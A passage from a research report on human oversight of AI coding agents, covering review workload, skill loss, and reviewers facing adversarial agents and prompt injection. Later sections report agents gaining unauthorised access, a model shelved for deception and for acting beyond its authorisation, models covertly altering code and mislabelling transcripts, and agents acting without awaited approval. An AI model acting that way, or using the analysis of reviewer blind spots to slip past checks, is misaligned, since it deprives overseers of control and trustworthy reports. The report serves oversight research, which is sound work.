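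### Parallel agents and the review of finished code

In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 participants used an interface for keeping track of several agents. With it, they completed more tasks, ran more agents at once and spent less effort tracking them. The interface did not measurably improve their sense of control, and some felt less familiar with the code once the tool did the tracking for them, as the passive-processing account would predict.

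Developers also use agents to review other agents' work. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) reports that they delegated review more extensively than any other part of supervision, but kept some of it to maintain their own understanding. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, yet 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents.

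The most detailed evidence on review comes from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged by using AI. A pull request is a proposed change to a program. Colleagues normally review it after it is written and decide whether it takes effect.

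The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's AI label. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
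| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

If the share of changes with human comments fell from 39% to 21% while the total number of changes grew 3.1 times, the number with comments grew about 1.7 times, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues also found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and most of the additional code received approval without comment or no human review at all.

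Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and they may have saved their comments for the changes that mattered most. The company also didn't reverse merged changes more often, and fixes after merging stayed flat. This is mildly reassuring, but these measures count only problems that someone noticed. The data also come from one company that gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, and the researchers could not isolate the cause of the shift in review.

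Data on how much time people spend on review is harder to find. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), developers at large organisations usually spend 10–15% of their working hours on it. If the number of changes per reviewer doubled and each took as long as before, that would rise to 20–30%. Larger changes could raise it further. Reviewers may also need longer for each change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

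In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 51% of technical users said agents had reduced their cognitive load, and 31% said agents had increased it. Of 67 people who described how they had lost time, 18% mentioned verifying the output, which sometimes took more time than the agent had saved.

*The End of Code Review* concludes that agents should replace human reviewers altogether. It argues that requiring people to review AI-written code creates a bottleneck and provides only an appearance of assurance. The company's records support the bottleneck claim. They don't show that automated reviewers find the faults people would have found, because they count the changes reviewed and not the faults caught.

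### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Records of clicks and comments don't show how people decide whether an agent's work is good. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society research institute, July 2026) describes this process, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do ordinary research tasks in a scientifically acceptable way.

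The team did much of its oversight before and after a run and did not watch the agents continuously. Members decided what to put in the instructions, and later examined the results, logs and failures. Passi and Singh call the first steering and the second post-hoc auditing. Real-time monitoring, which includes approval gates, happens between the two.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method averaged each fly's speeds and then averaged across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the range the test accepted. The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached the answer.

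A gate that showed only the final figures would have let this error through. Plan approval might also have failed, because a plan to compare average speeds would look right and the error was in how the agent carried it out. The pilots in Olson and Sarter's study had the most trouble with this kind of conflict. Action approval could have worked if the reviewer had seen the code that selected one fly and had known the laboratory's method.

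Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, first checked a plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong. This quick check relied on a fact about flies rather than on the agent's explanation, so it worked much like a second instrument in a cockpit.

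Even so, it could miss a serious error. The programming language Python numbers list items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent moved data between them without adjusting for this, every label would be off by one video frame, but the program would run without errors and the plot would still look plausible.

The team also debated how much to steer the agents. They could provide only the goal and the data, or spell out much of the method as well. Detailed instructions could prevent errors, but they could also leave so little of the scientific work to the agent that the test no longer measured its ability. Outside a test, an engineer would gladly supply the method, but writing out every important detail takes time and removes much of the benefit of delegating.

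Auditing can also take far longer than a simple task justifies. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. In the fan-out formula, that half hour would count as interaction time.

Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can observe what it does and can control it. They think developers have concentrated on pause buttons and approval prompts because these are easier to build than a usable account of an agent's work. Their remedies include letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and requiring employers to give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop an agent.

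The laboratory cases support the claim that reviewers need knowledge and observation, but they can't show how often oversight fails without them, because Passi and Singh selected the cases to illustrate problems and don't report how many runs went well. The scientists were also looking for failures, knew the correct methods and could examine a run after it had finished. A product manager approving an agent's work between meetings would have none of these advantages, so the scientists may have had better conditions for oversight than most users do.

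## Studies of skill after long use of automation

The scientists in Passi and Singh's laboratory caught the fruit-fly shortcut because they knew the correct method from doing such analyses themselves. People who leave that work to an agent for years may forget the method, and those who start their careers with agents may never learn it. Skill loss is the slowest part of the out-of-the-loop problem to develop and the hardest to study, because a short experiment can't show what happens over a decade. The best evidence on long use comes from airline pilots.

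### What airline pilots kept and lost

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, nearly three-quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer that tracks the route and sets up each leg.

To measure hand-eye skill, the researchers had the pilots fly with varying amounts of automation and counted how often they strayed from an assigned course, missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots or missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet. Only two pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. Yet all the pilots flew reasonably well without them. While arriving at the airport, they missed 15% of assigned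 speeds and 10% of altitudes, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot, but these differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble in the busy minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two manual conditions.

To measure cognitive skill, the researchers took away the flight management computer and had the pilots navigate by radio beacon, which none of them still practised. All but one could tune the equipment, and all but one reached the beacon. But seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no errors. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of these things is "flat-out intellectual work".

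The researchers also made three instruments fail after disabling the system that normally warns of failures.

| Faulty instrument | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their heading |
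| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed a problem in 47 of 48 cases but often handled it badly. All five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. Pilots who had practised with puzzling readings did no better, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with 16 pilots the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose the skills it replaces, but easily distracted people might make more errors however much they had practised.

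The study's main weakness is that it tested the pilots only once, so nobody knows how well they navigated before they had a computer to do it. The tests of hand-eye and cognitive skill were also too different to compare error rates directly. But an older experiment supports the same split between the two kinds of skill. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that newly trained pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their control of the aircraft but forgot many of the procedures.

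### Doctors working without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, a random schedule determined which days the software was on.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31%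 lower (odds ratio 0.69).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

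The detection rate on days with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, although trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. A loss of skill could explain both falls, but so could a change in the patients. Budzyń and colleagues later described their study as hypothesis-generating.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest "skill reallocation", in which doctors who rely on AI to spot growths attend more to other parts of the examination. Either would be a change of habit, which might reverse much faster than a loss of knowledge. The equivalent in overseeing agents would be a reviewer who gets used to a classifier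 that blocks dangerous commands and then reads commands too casually on a system without one.

Later studies have not found the same decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not fall, though doctors may have improved with experience during that time, which could hide some loss of skill.

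Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
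| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the periods before and after AI, although the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from about 28% to 23%. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. Mori worked on both studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

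### Programmers who learn with AI

Many future reviewers of agents will not have learned their work before they had automation, as experienced pilots and doctors did. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI affects learning with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned half of the engineers to use an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, then took a quiz without AI.

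According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Engineer's Codex gives a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.74, so the gap was about three-quarters of the typical spread in scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a random engineer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

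The largest gap was in debugging. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them to debug.

Scores also seemed to depend on how the engineers used the AI. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. These groups are tiny. The engineers also chose their own approach, so the difference may arise because the more curious or capable ones asked better questions.

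The main objection to the study is that it was short. The quiz came minutes after a 35-minute task, so it measured what people picked up that day, and engineers who used Trio for months might catch up. The study also measured how people learn a new skill, so it can't show whether experts lose skills they already have. And the assistant answered questions in a sidebar, whereas an agent does the work itself.

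Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested a setup closer to an approval gate. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that proposed code changes for them to accept or reject. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users built more accurate games but understood their own code much less well, with an effect size above 0.80. Those who accepted changes automatically or pasted the instructions straight into the prompt tended to understand less.

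The students then had to extend their games without the agent. The agent users did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. Balepur and colleagues report that the agent users did worse after adjusting for the quality of the first version. That adjustment is hard to interpret because a student who wrote a good game by hand was probably a stronger programmer than one whose agent wrote an equally good game.

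The agent users did worse on three of the four types of question, such as which functions their code contained. The exception was predicting how the website would change if someone altered a piece of code. This is the closest of the four to judging a proposed action, so the result is more encouraging for gates. But each student answered at most three such questions, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

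*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) also found, in an experiment with logic puzzles, that people who requested AI help did worse once it was no longer available. No study seems to have tracked programmers in this way over several years. Part of the difficulty, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), is that experiments can measure skill only in small groups, and the usage records that cover huge numbers of people don't show what those people can do without AI.

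### What engineers say about their own skills

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Some described a "paradox of supervision": supervising Claude requires the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. One person worried more about being unable to use AI safely than about being unable to do the work alone. A security engineer recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that someone less experienced might have accepted.

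Other employees were less concerned. One admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if necessary, and another said that exploring ideas with Claude had made learning faster. These are all self-reports from employees of the company that makes Claude. Their answers were not anonymous, enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, and the published account doesn't say how many people shared the worry about supervision.

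Other surveys also had mixed results. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software* (2026), developers reported that with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugger and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, some of whom said they had learned new skills with AI.

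### Which skills an approver needs

To reject a bad database migration, an engineer needs to know roughly what a good one contains, keep track of which steps the agent has finished, and check the agent's account against the server. They don't need to be able to write a good migration quickly. These tasks are much like the ones that gave the pilots trouble. The pilots kept their skill at scanning instruments and handling the controls, but those skills are almost no use to someone reviewing an agent's actions. If reviewers follow the same pattern, they will still be able to do the work themselves but will lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

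The comparison isn't exact, because programming has no clear equivalent of steering. Even remembering a command's syntax is a mental skill, and people may forget it as quickly as they forget how to plan a migration.

The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but they had trouble finding the cause while still flying. A reviewer at an approval gate has more time for that. However, the pilots noticed faults in instruments they were actively using to fly, and a harmful step in a plan may produce no odd reading at all. The reviewer then needs to know what should come next, which is the knowledge that was weakest in the pilots.

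Loss of skill is therefore a reason to expect gates to get worse over the years, especially as people who learned without agents retire, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how much worse. A reviewer who reads requests carefully also gets some practice at judging them, unlike a pilot who thinks about something else while the automation flies the plane.

### Practice without the agent

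Aviation's usual remedy is for pilots to switch off the automation occasionally and fly by hand. Casner and colleagues recommend that pilots also practise navigation and diagnosis, perhaps on a computer-based simulator, and more actively follow what the automation is doing. Their results offer little evidence that this would work. None of the pilots practised navigating by radio beacon, so the researchers could not test whether such practice helps, and practice with puzzling readings made no difference.

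Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduling periods when doctors work without AI and keeping separate records of their performance with and without it. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell. If that fall was a real loss of skill, regular work without AI did not prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might work better, because doctors rarely find out when they miss an adenoma in ordinary work.

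Some of Anthropic's engineers occasionally do a task by hand to maintain their skills, even when they know Claude could do it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies rotate overseers and protect their skills in the work they supervise. No published experiment appears to have tested whether either measure helps supervisors catch an agent's mistakes.

The indirect evidence is promising. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who knew more about web development understood their code better, even when an agent had written it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden defects than less advanced programmers did. Both results suggest that skill helps people review an agent's work, but neither shows that a few hours of practice a month would preserve that skill.

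Researchers could run a direct test by randomly assigning some engineers to do one task in five without an agent for six months. Another group could spend the same time finding faults in plans and then hearing what they had missed. The researchers could then plant harmful requests in everyone's normal work and compare the miss rates. If judgement fades faster than execution, practice at finding faults should help more than typing commands by hand.

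Companies would also need a way to tell which reviewers were losing their skills, and the quality of their everyday work may not reveal it. With the agent, students who knew little about web development built games as accurate as those of students who knew a lot. Yao (2026) similarly argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, that two people can produce the same work with AI while only one of them is learning. Yao told them apart using contests that ban AI and have supervisors in the room.

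## Tests with attacks and deceptive agents

A reviewer who keeps their skills may still approve a harmful request if someone has designed it to get past them. The classic research offers very little on this, and that is the largest gap between the older evidence and the job of approving an agent's actions. Unlike a failing autopilot or a stuck valve, a deceptive agent might choose harmful actions that its reviewer will miss and wait until the reviewer has stopped looking. A person who hides instructions in a web page that the agent will read might do the same.

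### Error, attack and strategy

A harmful request can reach a reviewer in three ways, and the older findings apply to each to a different extent.

An agent makes an honest error when it misreads the request or the state of the server. The cause of the harm is unrelated to what the reviewer tends to overlook, so findings about operators and faulty machines apply most directly to these errors. The honest errors that reach the reviewer still aren't a random sample, because tests and automated checks have already removed the obvious ones.

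In a prompt injection attack, an outsider places instructions in material that the agent reads while it works, and the agent proposes steps that serve the attacker. The attacker usually can't observe the reviewer but can buy the same agent and study how people generally respond to its requests.

A strategic agent has a goal of its own that its users would reject, and it takes their oversight into account when it acts. It may have a lot of information about the person reviewing its actions, because it has a record of what that person has approved and questioned.

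Some real cases fall between honest error and deliberate deception. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), written when the company knew of three of the four incidents, blames motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, as well as poor security. An agent that reasons its way to the conclusion it needs can give a reviewer a misleading account without planning to deceive.

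### Why an average detection rate is no floor

Suppose that harmful steps come in ten equally common kinds. A reviewer catches 95% of nine kinds, such as deleting the wrong folder, but only 20% of the tenth. If faults arise at random, the share caught is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

A study that planted faults of all ten kinds would report this figure, and a company might reasonably be satisfied with it. A planner that had identified the weak spot would use only the tenth kind, and the reviewer would catch 20%. Even a planner that was uncertain could pick the tenth kind half the time and otherwise pick at random, and the reviewer would catch about 54%.

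The example also affects which improvements are worth paying for. The table compares two training programmes that raise the average by nearly the same amount.

| Reviewer | Catches of the nine kinds | Catches of the tenth kind | Random faults caught | Faults caught from an informed planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95% | 20% | 87.5% | 20% |
| After practice on the nine kinds | 99% | 20% | 91.1% | 20% |
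| After practice on the tenth kind | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 60% |

A reviewer facing an adversary may therefore catch a smaller share of faults than the average detection rate from a study without one. The share could even fall below the 20%, because researchers can only test the kinds of fault they have thought of. A reviewer who expects an attack might do better than these figures.

The same caution applies to the experiments with agents. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even though these were clearly dangerous, and an adversary would have no reason to make the danger clear.

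### Baggage screening

Airport security officers do face adversaries, but too rarely for an airport to estimate its miss rate from real smugglers. Many X-ray machines therefore use threat image projection. The software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real bag, records whether the officer flags it and then tells the officer the result.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) examined when these results fairly measure one officer's performance in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*. They recommended combining many results and using a large library of pictures that represents what officers have to find, since some objects and bags are much harder than others.

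High scores on even a large image library may not mean that an officer will detect objects that aren't in it. Smith, Redford and colleagues (2005), in *Specific-Token Effects in Screening Tasks*, trained people to find certain categories of object in cluttered images. Their performance dropped when unfamiliar members of the same categories appeared, which suggests that they had partly learned the specific images rather than the categories.

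Undercover tests come closer to measuring the worst case. ABC News reported in 2015 that teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Checkpoints use body scanners and searches as well as X-ray images, and the department kept the details secret, so outsiders can't compare this result with the same officers' scores on projected images. The testers probably also knew more about checkpoints than most smugglers do. Even so, the failure rate was far too high, and officers' routine scores might not have revealed it.

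### Phishing exercises

In a phishing exercise, a company sends its staff imitation scam emails and counts how many people click. The employees' task resembles a reviewer's at an approval gate, because they have to spot a rare harmful message that someone has written to look like the many ordinary ones.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a US hospital system over eight months. Between 1.8% and 30.8% of employees clicked, depending on the email. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained ones. The choice of email therefore mattered far more than the training, and in a real attack the attacker makes that choice. By the end, more than half of the employees had clicked at least once, so a low failure rate per email gave little protection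 over many emails.

This makes it less likely that companies can train reviewers to resist attacks. It is still consistent with the laboratory result that students who had experienced an aid's failures caught more of them later. Those students met the same kind of failure again, while phishing emails vary, as an attacker's requests would.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company. Training people after they clicked did not make them more resistant to phishing and may have made them more susceptible. But when employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails, enough of them used it quickly for the company to detect new campaigns, which could protect colleagues who would otherwise have clicked.

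With most approval gates, an engineer who refuses a strange command usually tells the agent to do something else, and nobody else hears about it. If an attacker has targeted many users of the same agent, a report from one of them could let the developer block the request for everyone. Reports would help less against a strategic agent that adapts to one reviewer, since other people might never receive a similar request.

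### Lie detection

Research on human liars gives little reason to expect reviewers to catch a deceptive agent by judging whether its explanation sounds honest. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, in which 24,483 judges tried to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Experts such as police officers did no better than other people.

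In the signal-detection model with two bell curves, these rates mean that the curves for lies and truths are only about 0.2 standard deviations apart. For the people who approved or denied an agent's actions in Yan's experiment, the separation was about 1.8. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is probably partly because Yan's participants could see what the agent was going to do, while the judges of lies had only what the speaker said and how they said it.

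A verdict of "lie" in these studies is also almost useless when lies are rare. Judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths deceptive, so the verdict raises the odds of a lie by a factor of 47 ÷ 39, or about 1.2. If one explanation in 1,000 were deceptive, one that a reviewer judged deceptive would still have only about a 1.2 in 1,000 chance of being so.

In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Park, Levine and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie in their own lives. Most had relied on what other people told them, on physical evidence or on a confession, often well after the lie. Very few had relied on the liar's behaviour at the time. The judges in most experiments had no such evidence, but engineers often do. Like the research on persuasion and faithfulness, this supports showing reviewers evidence that the agent didn't write.

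### Measuring reviewers with planted requests

Anthropic's study with paid testers in effect applied threat image projection to coding agents. A company could do the same in everyday work, as long as it told reviewers that tests occur and made sure no planted command could run.

Measuring one reviewer's miss rate precisely would take a long time. Suppose a reviewer handles 50 requests a day and one in 200 is planted. They would meet 20 planted requests in 80 working days. If they missed 6, their estimated miss rate would be 30%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. An equally rough estimate for each of ten kinds of fault would take 200 planted requests, or 800 working days. A company would therefore have to combine results from many reviewers, much as Hofer and Schwaninger advise. It would learn which kinds of fault its staff tend to miss long before it learned much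 about any one reviewer.

Planting requests to test reviewers also changes the miss rate being measured. If one request in 1,000 is really harmful, adding five planted ones makes harmful-looking requests about six times as common, which should weaken the prevalence effect. The measured miss rate then applies only while the tests continue.

Planted requests come from a prepared library, so they mostly measure how often reviewers catch bad requests on average. Finding reviewers' weak spots requires testers who are assigned to get bad requests approved and who can change their approach when a reviewer catches them. No published study seems to have tested people this way while they approved an agent's commands over weeks of their own work.

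### How far current models deceive

Whether strategic agents are a practical concern depends on what current models do. Some evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved after internal safety tests. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October and offer it in ChatGPT and Codex (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what the user had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

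Both failures would undermine an approval gate. If an agent doesn't check back before acting, the reviewer can't refuse the action unless the software around the agent forces it to stop. If an agent misreports its earlier actions, the reviewer has to judge the next one using false information. The press accounts don't include how often either failure happened. OpenAI's tests detected the problem before release, which is encouraging, but tests are most likely to detect poorly hidden deception.

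Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Mislabelling matters for any company that uses one model to check another, because the checking model may mislabel the other's work to influence the outcome. The researchers built these scenarios to be high-stakes, so the results show what models can do, not how often they do it in routine work such as a database migration.

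In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post on the forum LessWrong, participants disagree about how strategic such behaviour is. One holds that current models don't take strategic steps to cover up their mistakes and generally admit them if asked. Another points to experiments in which models gamed their training, and the reply is that those experiments made gaming unusually easy. If the first view is right, a reviewer could learn a lot by asking an agent directly whether anything has gone wrong, but asking would be much less useful with a strategic agent.

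In March, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against frequent serious errors, but weaker evidence about a strategic agent, which would also have reason to behave well for weeks.

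Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes.

METR responded in October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers had less access to information than Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators. Such a review can find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning but not deception that the company's own tests missed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but the reviewers state that it removed nothing and that its feedback led only to minor changes that did not alter their conclusions.

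Anthropic's argument depends partly on its models having limited covert capabilities, so it may weaken as models improve. It also covers only catastrophes, and an agent too limited to cause one could still mislead an engineer about a deleted folder. But none of this evidence shows a model choosing its requests to exploit what a particular reviewer tends to miss. Honest error is probably still the most common reason for a harmful request. The planner in the worked example is possible, but nobody has measured how likely it is.

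### Attacks on the automated check

Developers have tested automated reviewers against adversaries more thoroughly than they have tested human reviewers. Red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to defeat a system, helped cut the miss rate of Anthropic's automated check from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that the company had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, so it had learned more than the testers' examples. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were synthetic and that 7% is not the miss rate in real use.

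The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent of one another. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent tests, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

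The classifier may also have contributed little, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about review. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Codex's automatic review, so review was associated with a success rate about 70% lower.

The evaluators had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. That makes the comparison between newer models fairer, but also means that nobody had adapted the attacks to the systems under test. An attacker with time to adapt them might succeed more often. The results are still the best available sign that automated review withstands attacks, and no comparable figure exists for human reviewers.

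### What a recorded request is worth

Defenders of approval gates can reply that a deceptive agent has to get past more than one tired engineer. The gate makes the agent submit a request, which stays on record. The agent's explanation may be false, but the request must contain the actual command that would do the harm, and other people and models can examine that command before or after it runs.

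A deceptive agent is also more likely to be caught the more harmful requests it makes. Even if a reviewer catches only 20% of them, the chance of catching at least one of ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But on average, four would get through before the reviewer caught the first. Catching one also gives no protection against later requests unless the reviewer treats it as a sign of deception, and most people who refuse a bad command probably assume that the agent made a mistake.

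A second check helps more if it misses different requests from the first. If software independently caught half of the requests that the first check catches least often, the two together would stop 60% of them (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), compared with 20% for the first check alone. An agent that understood both checks would look for a request that both tend to miss, so the benefit depends on keeping the checks different, and perhaps on the agent not knowing what the second one examines.

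Anthropic's search for its security incidents shows how well checking transcripts afterwards works in practice. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across these transcripts only in August, while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in a first pass, and found nothing else as serious.

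No team of people could have read that many transcripts, so records make possible a kind of oversight that a gate alone can't provide. But reviewing a January record in August can't prevent anything that happened in between. The prospect of an outside review also seems to have mattered, since the missing transcripts were found only because METR was going to see some.

One weakness of the reply is that the record doesn't depend on human approval. Software can log every command an agent runs whether or not a person clicks "yes" first, and the log will be more complete if it also covers commands that never reached an approval gate. A gate adds a pause before the action. For a reversible change, that pause is little more useful than a good log and a check soon afterwards. For an irreversible one, such as sending customer records to an outside address, the pause is the last chance to stop the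 harm, and a company could use it to run an independent check and get a second person's opinion.

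## Incident reports from aviation and from deployed agents

The pause before an irreversible action protects people only if the agent stops. In two widely reported incidents, users told an agent to wait for their approval and it went ahead without it. Two aviation accidents make a useful comparison because official investigators reconstructed both in detail and the pilots had the authority to overrule the automation. We can compare the cases by what the person could see, what they believed, how long they had to act and whether they could stop the machine.

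### Two approaches that ended in a crash

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had briefed a descent at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate. The same window on the autopilot's control panel showed an angle in one mode and a rate of descent in another. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, the angle would have appeared as "-3.3" and the rate as "-33".

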